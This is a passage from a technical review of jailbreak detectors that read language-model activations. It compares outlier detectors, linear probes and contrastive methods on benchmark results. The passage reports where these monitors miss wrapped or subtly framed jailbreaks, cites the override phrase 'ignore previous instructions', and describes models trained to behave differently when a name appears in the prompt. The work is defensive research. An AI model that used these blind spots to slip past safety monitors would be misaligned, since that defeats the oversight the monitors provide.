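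| Model | Mahalanobis | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

The sparse methods helped a good deal on GPT-oss but hardly at all on Qwen3, and FreqMask-KM did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance on Gemma. So high dimensionality hurts one-class detectors, but even with many dimensions removed, they do much worse than a probe trained on unsafe examples. The comparison favors the probe to the extent that the test inputs resemble its training examples, because one-class detectors are meant to catch attacks unlike those examples.

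Chen and colleagues also noticed that most unsafe inputs landed near a few of the safe clusters. When they used a small labelled sample to adjust the scores for each cluster, performance came close to the best achievable. This suggests that the same distance is much more suspicious near some clusters than near others, a difference that can't be learned from benign data alone.

### Near-perfect scores on the first tests

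Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *JailDAM*, the best-known one-class jailbreak detector, for models that take both images and text. It doesn't use the protected model's activations, because it is meant to work even when the defender can't see inside the model. They used GPT-4o to turn content policies into a list of short harmful concepts, such as "unauthorized access" under privacy. CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, then measures how closely each input matches each concept. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the pattern of matches for safe inputs, so a high reconstruction error marks a likely jailbreak.

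JailDAM therefore needs no harmful prompts for training, although its concept bank does contain some information about harm. During use, it can also replace a rarely used concept in the bank with whatever is new in a suspicious input. Nian and colleagues reported an overall AUROC of 0.955 on three collections of attacks, compared with 0.851 for the best earlier method they tested.

Hua and colleagues then showed that much simpler detectors, which used no learned projection or harmful examples, could beat it on the same test. They fitted the detectors to layer 16 activations from LLaVA, an open model for images and text, using the 414 benign samples mentioned earlier from the MM-Vet v2 question set. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.994, and distance to the three nearest neighbours reached 0.964.

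This is the strongest published number for one-class detection on activations, and it looks close to perfect. However, the benign test prompts were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet v2, only about a hundred, while every attack came from some other dataset. A detector that only distinguished MM-Vet questions from other prompts, regardless of harm, would have done almost as well. When Hua and colleagues plotted the LLaVA activations for this test, the benign and malicious prompts formed clearly separate clusters, but the two kinds overlapped heavily when they plotted all of their datasets.

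Vectors from FLAVA, a general image-and-text model unrelated to LLaVA, also gave a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.977 on the same test. Most of the separation therefore did not require the protected model's activations.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues argue that defenders should learn what safe use looks like instead of listing harms, because an attack has to depart from normal language to work. Their system, T3, uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public instruction sets. Three text-embedding models each turn every prompt into a vector. For each model, T3 computes four numbers that describe how well a new prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts. A one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture (several overlapping normal distributions, each with its own mean and spread) then scores the prompt using these 12 numbers.

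On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the SVM version had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. Its FPR at 95% TPR was 2% on OffensEval, compared with 52% for Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Perspective did better on Civil Comments, with 14% to T3's 17%.

These results are impressive for a system trained without toxic examples, but they have a weakness similar to the JailDAM test's. The safe test prompts came from the same instruction sets as the training data, while much of the toxic text came from online comments and social media posts. T3 may therefore have been separating instructions from comments as well as safe text from toxic text. The results don't show whether it would also flag a harmless social media post, such as a friendly one about football.

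The same issue affects T3's results in more than a dozen languages, where the SVM version's AUROC stayed near 0.98 on one benchmark even though it was trained only on English. A hateful Japanese sentence could stand out from safe English prompts just because it is in Japanese, so a better test would include harmless Japanese sentences.

Two of T3's four measures also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, since they define a prompt's neighbourhood by its distance to the others. The same prompt could get a different score in a different batch, so results on a batch full of toxic text may not carry over to ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

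### When the benign prompts are unfamiliar

Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on four fifths of the benign MM-Vet questions and first tested it on the remaining fifth and one set of attacks. Then, without retraining, they added two harmless datasets to the test that it had not been trained on: VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images, and a set of text-only instructions from Alpaca.

| Measure | Familiar benign prompts only | With unfamiliar benign prompts |
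|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Share of attacks caught | 0.976 | 0.945 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, so in the second test more than four alarms in ten were false. Precision fell partly because the added benign prompts gave the detector more chances to raise false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of benign prompts to attacks, so its fall shows that the new benign prompts were harder to tell from attacks than the old ones.

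The average reconstruction errors explain why: 0.099 for familiar benign prompts, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. The autoencoder thus tended to reconstruct harmless medical questions, such as one about an X-ray, slightly less accurately than jailbreaks, as with prompt B in the example. Errors on the Alpaca instructions mostly stayed low, so unfamiliar prompts don't always trigger the detector. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' simplicity.

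It is less certain how much this counts against detectors that use activations, because JailDAM uses CLIP vectors and Hua and colleagues did not report the same experiment for their Mahalanobis detector on LLaVA. That detector might do better, since a model that understands medical questions may represent them as ordinary requests. But the overlap in the LLaVA plots suggests that the detector's AUROC of 0.994 would also fall.

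The obvious remedy is to train on medical questions too, along with legal questions, code, poetry and every other legitimate use. This is practical for a narrow product such as a banking assistant, where a defender can collect most of what honest users ask. It is much harder for a general chatbot, whose users keep sending new kinds of harmless prompts. Each extension of the normal region may also let in some attacks, as the two-dimensional example showed.

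### Why harmful prompts can be typical

Besides raising false alarms on unfamiliar prompts, a one-class detector can miss harmful prompts that look ordinary, like prompt C. Hua and colleagues give an example of two similar questions about an online shop, one asking how to snipe the best deals there and the other asking how to snipe someone. The questions have almost the same words and form, so a detector can separate them only if its vectors strongly reflect what the asker wants to do.

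T3's results on harmful requests are consistent with this account. The table compares its FPR at 95% TPR with that of PolyGuard, a classifier trained on labelled harmful text.

| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | 54% | 45% | 72% |
| HarmBench | 67% | 59% | 65% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59% | 68% | 78% |
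| BeaverTails | 78% | 88% | 73% |
| XSTest | 81% | 88% | 87% |

T3 did well only on AdvBench, whose blunt commands have a distinctive style. To catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, it would have to flag about half of all safe prompts. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the share rises to more than four in five. Both rates are too high for practical use. T3 still beat PolyGuard on most of these benchmarks, so the figures also reflect how hard the task is even for detectors that learn from harmful examples. But if attacks had to look abnormal, T3 should have done much better.

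Ganguly and colleagues offer their own counter-example, an attack designed to look harmless that T3 still flags as an outlier. The attack, called HILL, rewrites harmful commands as a student's questions, along the lines of "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.98 and an FPR of 4.4% at 95% TPR. It is unclear whether T3 responded to the hidden purpose or just to the unusual phrasing, and a real student's question in the same form might stand out as much.

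They also found that T3 and every other method they tried did no better than guessing on a public set of paired chatbot answers. They treated the answer that human raters preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful, but the two often differed by only a phrase, and many of the "safe" answers contained profanity. They conclude that one-class detection works if the safe examples represent safe use and harmful content lies elsewhere. That seems right, but it leaves most of the question open, because the defender still needs to know whether harmful content lies elsewhere.

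Probability theory makes the gap precise. For a prompt with activation $z$, the odds that it is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid z)}{P(\text{benign} \mid z)} = \frac{p(z \mid \text{harmful})}{p(z \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{benign})}.$$

A one-class detector estimates only $p(z \mid \text{benign})$, which is how common an activation $z$ is among benign prompts. Ranking prompts by that alone would give the right order if $p(z \mid \text{harmful})$ were the same everywhere in activation space, but it isn't. For example, a question about an X-ray is rare among MM-Vet questions but probably even rarer among attacks, so its odds of being harmful are low. Contrastive detectors also estimate $p(z \mid \text{harmful})$, which requires harmful examples.

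A detector can also apply the outlier test to only the part of the activation where jailbreaks are more likely to be unusual. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt's goal from its framing. For example, someone who wants to cheat in an online exam might ask for a guide directly, or frame the same request as a film script in which a character explains how to do it. A module trained on pairs of prompts that share either the goal or the framing, but not both, splits each activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. A detector called FrameShield then looks for anomalies in the framing vector alone.

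This could catch a prompt like C if its framing is unusual and the rest of the activation had been obscuring that. It might also flag a screenwriter's genuine request. The method also loses some of the appeal of one-class detection, because Farzam and colleagues built their pairs from existing jailbreak prompts as well as benign ones. A new attack with a framing unlike any in those pairs might not show up clearly in the framing vector.

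### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

Outside jailbreaks, researchers have tested whether outliers in a model's activations reveal that it is behaving abnormally. The research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it contains the name Bob. A detector is trained only on Alice prompts and then has to pick out the Bob prompts. The training questions are easy and the test questions are hard, so that the normal prompts also differ between training and testing. An early method achieved an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could succeed on this task just by detecting which name is in the prompt.

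Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names of each type and testing on names that the detector had not seen. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task and model scored at least 0.976 and often 1. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two types of name.

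An accidental fault in one task, the science questions, reproduces the problem of unfamiliar benign prompts. More than 99 percent of the easy examples had the answer "true", and more than 99 percent of the hard ones had the answer "false". This shift was unrelated to Alice or Bob, but the detectors for Mistral averaged only 0.52 on the task, and they may well have been responding to the change in the answers.

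Detection improved when the detector could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts. The best such method looks for directions in which the new data vary much more than the trusted data, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. For jailbreaks, this would be like searching a week of traffic for a new cluster. It could expose an attack that many people were using, but would help little against the first attempt.

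The choice of algorithm mattered surprisingly little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a cruder score, which counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active for a prompt but never were in the trusted data. No detector did well when the average Alice and Bob activations were very close relative to the activations' spread. Johnston and colleagues found larger differences when they changed what the detector measured. Scores based on how much each part of the network influenced the answer were worse on average, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where scores based on activations did not.

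## How harmful-region classifiers recognise a harmful request

Most harmful-region classifiers separate harmful from benign activations with a flat boundary, and they differ mainly in how they choose its direction.

### Mean-difference directions and logistic probes

The simplest method needs only two averages. If $\mu_H$ is the mean activation of the harmful examples and $\mu_B$ that of the benign ones, the mean-difference direction is

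$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}.$$

A new prompt with activation $z$ gets the score $w \cdot z$, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$. Llorente-Saguer points out that Arditi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction with the same formula as $w$. But they used a different token position, and they chose the direction by its effect on the model's refusals rather than by how well it separates prompts.

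A logistic probe instead learns a weight for each coordinate and an offset $b$, so that the estimated probability

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

is high for the harmful training examples and low for the benign ones. Its default threshold is a probability of one half, where $w \cdot z + b = 0$. The training takes account of how much prompts vary within each group. If a coordinate differs between the two averages but also varies widely among benign prompts, the mean-difference direction still gives it a large weight, whereas the probe can reduce it. However, a few hundred examples can't pin down thousands of weights, so training normally penalises large ones.

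Both scores depend only on the activation's component along $w$. Moving the activation in any perpendicular direction leaves a probe's score unchanged (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

### The four prompts again

In the two-dimensional example of the Mahalanobis distance, benign activations had a mean of (0, 0). If harmful activations have a mean of (0, 4), the mean-difference direction points straight up, a prompt's score is its second coordinate, and a threshold halfway between the means is a horizontal line at height 2.

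| Prompt | Position | Score | Mean-difference rule | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain harmful request | (0, 4) | 4 | Caught | Caught |
| B: unfamiliar benign prompt | (12, 0) | 0 | Cleared | Flagged wrongly |
| C: subtle jailbreak | (3, 1) | 1 | Missed | Missed |
| D: strange-looking jailbreak | (12, 1) | 1 | Missed | Caught |

The rule doesn't use the first coordinate, so it clears B but also misses D. To catch C and D, the defender would have to lower the line below 1. If benign heights followed a normal distribution, that would raise the FPR from about 2 percent to at least 16 percent. This is still lower than the 37 percent that the one-class detector would need to catch C.

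The mean-difference rule flags everything above the line, a region called a half-space, however far it lies from any known example. A defender could also draw a closed region around the harmful examples, such as a circle of radius 2 centred on (0, 4). If a wrapper moved request A sideways to (12, 4), the half-space would still catch it but the circle would not. But the half-space would also flag a new kind of harmless prompt at (12, 5), even though the defender has never seen a harmful request there. Gao and colleagues found that most jailbreaks lay outside a ball around plain harmful requests, which is a reason to prefer the half-space, at least when the training data contains no jailbreaks.

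Boundaries can also curve. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, train support vector machines whose scores depend on a new activation's similarity to each training example,

$$k(z, z_i) = e^{-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2},$$

which fades to zero with distance. They train one for each layer at eight token positions and keep the most accurate. A random forest (a vote among small decision trees) then combines their outputs with the activations' projections onto the refusal direction.

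On a small Qwen model, this defence cut the success rate of AutoDAN attacks from 48 to zero percent and of PAIR attacks from 51 to 6 percent. The forest had been trained on other AutoDAN and PAIR prompts. Against PromptInject, a set of "ignore previous instructions" attacks that was not in the training data, the success rate fell only from 50 to 41 percent. The defence caused no extra refusals of harmless prompts on this model, but those prompts were science and common-sense questions, which are easy to tell from attacks.

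### Similarity to the model's own refusal words

A defender can also find a direction without fitting a boundary to many labelled prompts. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with the words a model produces when it refuses. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation shows roughly which words that activation makes more likely.

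Jiang and colleagues first collected common refusal words from a model's answers to harmful prompts. They then applied the unembedding matrix to the last-token activations, looked at the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer, and added any further refusal words until few new ones appeared. The published list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "deadly". The refusal vector $r$ has a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If $h_l$ is the vector of token scores at layer $l$, the prompt's refusal strength at that layer is the cosine similarity

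$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

The detector uses the range of layers in which the gap between six safe and six unsafe prompts was larger than at the final layer. For the image-and-text model LLaVA, these were layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ over that range.

On LLaVA, this gave an AUROC of 0.868 on XSTest and 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks that use images. The 0.997 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the benign prompts in that test came from MM-Vet, so a detector could score well by telling the datasets apart, as in the test of JailDAM. The choice of layers mattered. On FigImg, which hides harmful requests in pictures of text, the AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers and 0.50 with only the others. But one of the six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers had the same form as the FigImg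 attack.

This detector measures refusal, which successful jailbreaks may suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that refusal strength was lower for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and peaked at later layers. The method depends on some refusal signal remaining in the middle layers. However, many of the listed words describe harm more than refusal, so the vector may capture some of both.

### Plain harmful requests

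Llorente-Saguer ran the broadest test of flat boundaries, on 12 models from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, with the refusal direction removed from its weights. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer also tested the directions on harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and on 250 harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous.

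The best method started from the mean-difference direction and adjusted it so that as many harmful training prompts as possible scored above benign ones. The table shows averages over the 12 models for this method, two baselines fitted only to benign prompts, and a random direction.

| Score | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.975 | 70.6% |
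| Position along the main direction of benign variation | 0.665 | 1.1% |
| Angle from the benign mean | 0.607 | 0.3% |
| Position along a random direction | 0.641 | 3.2% |

The adjusted direction was on average only 9 degrees from the mean-difference direction, and their AUROCs were almost equal, but the adjusted direction caught 9 more of every 100 harmful prompts at the same FPR. AUROC can be misleading here. ShieldGemma, a dedicated text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30 percent of harmful prompts at a 1 percent FPR. Of two other text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 caught 93 percent and WildGuard caught more than 99 percent.

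In each family, the AUROC for the abliterated model, which had refusal removed, was within 0.007 of that for the chat model. The TPR changed more, falling from 83 to 72 percent on Qwen2.5 and rising from 86 to 89 percent on Llama-3.2. The classifier therefore works without an intact refusal mechanism, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

These results are strong evidence that a few labelled examples can locate plain harmful requests, but much weaker evidence against one-class detection. Neither benign-only baseline exceeded 0.78 AUROC on any model, but a random direction did about as well as they did, and neither rescales distances by the spread of benign prompts, as Mahalanobis distance does. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance did better than these baselines' averages, though on different models and prompts.

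The 12 models were also small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, although AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above when Llorente-Saguer tested larger Qwen models of up to 9 billion. The more serious limit is that every harmful prompt was a plain English request, with no suffix, story or other disguise.

### The same requests inside a wrapper

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested how putting a request inside a jailbreak template affects a classifier trained on plain requests. Doda used SafeSwitch's probes, which compress the last-token activation to 64 numbers before classifying it. Doda tested the probes first on harmful SorryBench requests they had not been trained on, then on the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

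| Share flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in a wrapper | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Unfamiliar requests can't explain the drop, because the underlying requests were identical and the probes also caught at least 96 percent of plain requests from two other datasets. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because the probes already flagged between 23 and 36 percent of harmless XSTest questions.

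One possible cause is that 64 numbers are too few to capture what wrapped requests share with plain ones. Doda therefore trained wider probes, with up to 1,024 numbers. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72 to 78 percent on Llama, barely changed on Mistral and fell from 64 to 56 percent on OLMo3. This makes sense because a wider probe can use more directions, but it still trained only on plain prompts and so couldn't learn which directions matter once a request is wrapped.

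The geometry of the misses points the same way. A probe with 64 intermediate numbers responds only to a 64-dimensional slice of the activation space. For any direction $d$, Doda calculated the share of its squared length that lies in this slice,

$$E(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2},$$

where $\Pi$ projects a vector onto the slice. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have a share of about 1.6 percent.

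| Direction from the benign mean to the mean of | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Missed jailbreaks | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

The missed jailbreaks, like prompt D in the example, thus differed from benign prompts almost entirely in ways the probes did not measure. Doda also found that, within the slice, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 with the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts. This suggests that the probes catch a jailbreak when its activation still resembles that of a plain harmful request. Some of the cosine similarity is automatic, however, because the caught jailbreaks are by definition the ones the probe classified as harmful.

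The harm signal was still present in part of the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probes flagged all 279 when they read the request's own tokens. But when each prompt was judged by its highest score at any token, the probes flagged every XSTest question as well as every jailbreak, so a high score at one token means little without the pattern of scores around it.

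### Harm or surface patterns

A classifier can separate two datasets without detecting harm. Before fitting any directions, Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt ended in punctuation. Checking only the last character would have given an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation, but other differences in style are harder to remove.

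In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mostly learn such patterns. They trained support vector machines as probes on last-token activations from seven models, using pairs of benign and malicious datasets. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was also more than 95 percent accurate on most pairs. The probes' high accuracy is therefore not evidence that they learned anything deeper than wording, although this result doesn't prove that they relied on word counts.

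Accuracy fell sharply on datasets the probes weren't trained on. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and the unsafe prompts in BeaverTails, detected 29 percent of HarmBench and 42 percent of AdvBench. When Wang and colleagues replaced BeaverTails with ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for Gemma-3-27B detected none of HarmBench and 1 percent of AdvBench.

A result of zero suggests a consistent mistake, since random guessing would catch about half. The cause may be that the harmful training prompts were questions, while the benign ones from Alpaca were mostly commands. AdvBench consists of harmful commands, so a probe that had learned to treat commands as benign would miss nearly all of them.

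Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent as benign. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless XSTest questions, such as one about killing a Python process.

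The recovery after rephrasing is strong evidence that style heavily influenced these probes, although some of the substitutions were odd and might have affected the probes for other reasons. Training a probe on one benign and one malicious dataset doesn't favour harmfulness over style if both predict the labels equally well. The activations may still contain a better signal, since three of the models answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe.

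Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, so that the probes could not rely on those words alone. On types of prompt absent from training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they did detect something beyond vocabulary. Their advantage shrank on OR-Bench, another set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but at most 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

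### Leaving one dataset out

Results like these depend heavily on which datasets the researchers use for training and testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a more systematic test, leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. With $K$ datasets, the researcher trains $K$ classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each on the one left out. Ordinary cross-validation also tests on new prompts, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

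Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. For logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. On three other models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points. Results also varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probes caught 91 percent of AdvBench but only 43 percent of HarmBench when each was left out of training. They flagged fewer than 1 percent of prompts from one set of benign instructions but 17 percent of ordinary business emails.

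Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their dataset. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activation 89 percent of the time. Fomin tried to remove this information by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that the directions also carried information about harm. Six other standard remedies helped little or not at all.

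Part of the measured drop may come from pooling. The LODO figure combines scores from 17 different classifiers (two of the datasets were merged), and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. This can lower the pooled AUROC even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well.

Even under LODO, the probes with a stricter threshold caught 60 percent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, while Llama Guard caught 29 percent at 3.0 percent. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97 percent while the probes caught 65 percent.

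### Probes that transfer better

If models can identify harmful prompts when asked, asking them might give a defender a better signal. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appends a short instruction to the user's prompt, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe uses the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and lets the model answer the original prompt without processing it again.

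David and Fomin tested this with LODO on nine datasets containing malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936. Asking the model to sort prompts into meaningless classes, A and B, worked almost as well, so the gain in AUROC came mainly from asking for a classification at all. Naming the real classes mattered more at a 1 percent FPR, where it raised Llama's average TPR by 20 points, while using A and B lowered it by 8.

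The instruction seems to make the model represent different kinds of attack more similarly. On Gemma, David and Fomin calculated a separate mean-difference direction for each source of malicious prompts. Without the instruction, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With it, the similarity rose to 0.90, so a boundary fitted to some attacks was much more likely to work on the others. There was less room for improvement on Llama and Qwen, because a direction calculated from some sources already worked well on the rest.

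Combining activations from all tokens also helped. On Llama without the added instruction, probes that did this had average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for probes that used only the last token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes which worked on short prompts failed on long ones. New probe designs fixed this problem, but generalising broadly also required varied training data.

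Some probes still work on models trained from the one they were fitted to. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models trained from those bases. The harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC never fell by more than about 0.015. Other probes transfer poorly. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, the direction rotated by 73 degrees between the base and chat versions of Gemma-3. At a 1 percent FPR, the base model's direction detected 18 percent of harmful prompts on the chat model, compared with 75 percent for a newly fitted direction.

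Catching unfamiliar attacks with few false alarms is still the hardest requirement. The table shows the share of malicious prompts that David and Fomin's last-token probes caught at a 1 percent false positive rate, before and after the researchers added the instruction. Each probe was tested on a dataset that was absent from its training data.

| Unseen dataset | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
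| AdvBench (plain requests) | 78% → 94% | 21% → 84% | 61% → 77% |
| HarmBench (plain requests) | 24% → 45% | 17% → 62% | 31% → 47% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 18% → 43% | 8% → 35% | 12% → 19% |

The instruction helped in every case shown, and more than doubled the share of jailbreaks the probes caught on Llama and Gemma. The improved probes still missed more than half of the jailbreaks on each of the three models.

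## Detectors that compare a prompt with both benign and harmful examples

A contrastive detector scores a prompt by how much closer it lies to a reference set of harmful examples than to a reference set of benign ones. It measures distances, as many one-class detectors do, but it needs labelled harmful prompts, as a harmful-region classifier does. The main argument for combining the two approaches comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics.

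### One probability or a ratio of two

Suppose a defender can tolerate false alarms on a share $\alpha$ of benign prompts and wants to catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. If the defender knew exactly how the activations of benign and harmful prompts are distributed, the best rule would be to flag a prompt with activation $z$ whenever

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(z \mid \text{harmful})}{p(z \mid \text{benign})} > \eta,$$

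where the threshold $\eta$ gives an FPR of $\alpha$. According to the lemma, no other rule with that FPR or a lower one has a higher TPR.

Flagging a region of activation space catches some attacks and raises some false alarms, and the ratio measures how many attacks the defender catches per false alarm. If the number of false alarms is limited, the defender catches the most attacks by flagging the regions with the highest ratio first. A one-class detector instead starts with the regions where benign prompts are rarest, however few attacks those regions contain. Here is an invented example with four regions of equal size.

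| Region | Share of benign prompts | Share of attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 93% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Stories with personas | 4% | 60% | 15 |
| Medical images | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Gibberish strings | 1% | 29% | 29 |

With the false positive rate limited to 5 percent, the ratio rule flags the gibberish and the personas and catches 89 percent of attacks. The one-class rule flags the gibberish and then the medical images, which brings its false positive rate to 3 percent and catches 30 percent of attacks. It can then flag only half of the persona prompts before it reaches the limit, which raises its total to 60 percent of attacks.

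The one-class rule is the right choice when the defender knows nothing about the attacks. The defender then has no reason to expect attacks in one region more than another and can treat $p(z \mid \text{harmful})$ as constant, which makes the two rules agree. This assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, because attacks that are evenly spread over the raw activations may not be evenly spread after a projection. Few chatbot defenders know so little, since public collections contain thousands of jailbreaks.

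But the lemma assumes that both distributions are known and fixed. In practice, a defender has to estimate them from samples, and attackers can change the harmful one at will. A ratio fitted to last year's jailbreaks therefore approximates the best test for those jailbreaks, with no guarantee that it will work on new ones.

### Outlier exposure

Training outlier detectors on examples of outliers is an older idea than jailbreak detection. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on normal data plus an auxiliary set of outliers, aiming to detect kinds of outlier that were not in the training data. One of their examples shows how $p(z \mid \text{benign})$ can fail by itself. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, sometimes gave higher probabilities to pictures of house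 numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. Outlier exposure reduced this problem and improved detection on both text and images.

The training objective, as set out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), adds a second penalty to the usual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'), f(x), y)\big]\Big].$$

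The first term trains the model $f$ on its ordinary task with normal data. The second penalises it for treating the auxiliary outliers $x'$ as normal, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. For a classifier, the penalty trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all labels when the input is an outlier.

How well this works depends on the outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images helped little in finding manufacturing defects, and that the method falls short when normal data are highly diverse or anomalies very subtle. Chatbot traffic is highly diverse, and many jailbreaks are subtle. But a defender against jailbreaks can use real harmful prompts as outliers, and these should resemble future attacks much more than random photographs resemble a scratched part.

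Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured Mahalanobis distance on the internal features of image classifiers. When they used example outliers to decide how many principal directions to keep, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made detection worse on others. A jailbreak detector could have the same problem, because the directions that separate known attacks from benign prompts may not include the ones that distinguish a new attack.

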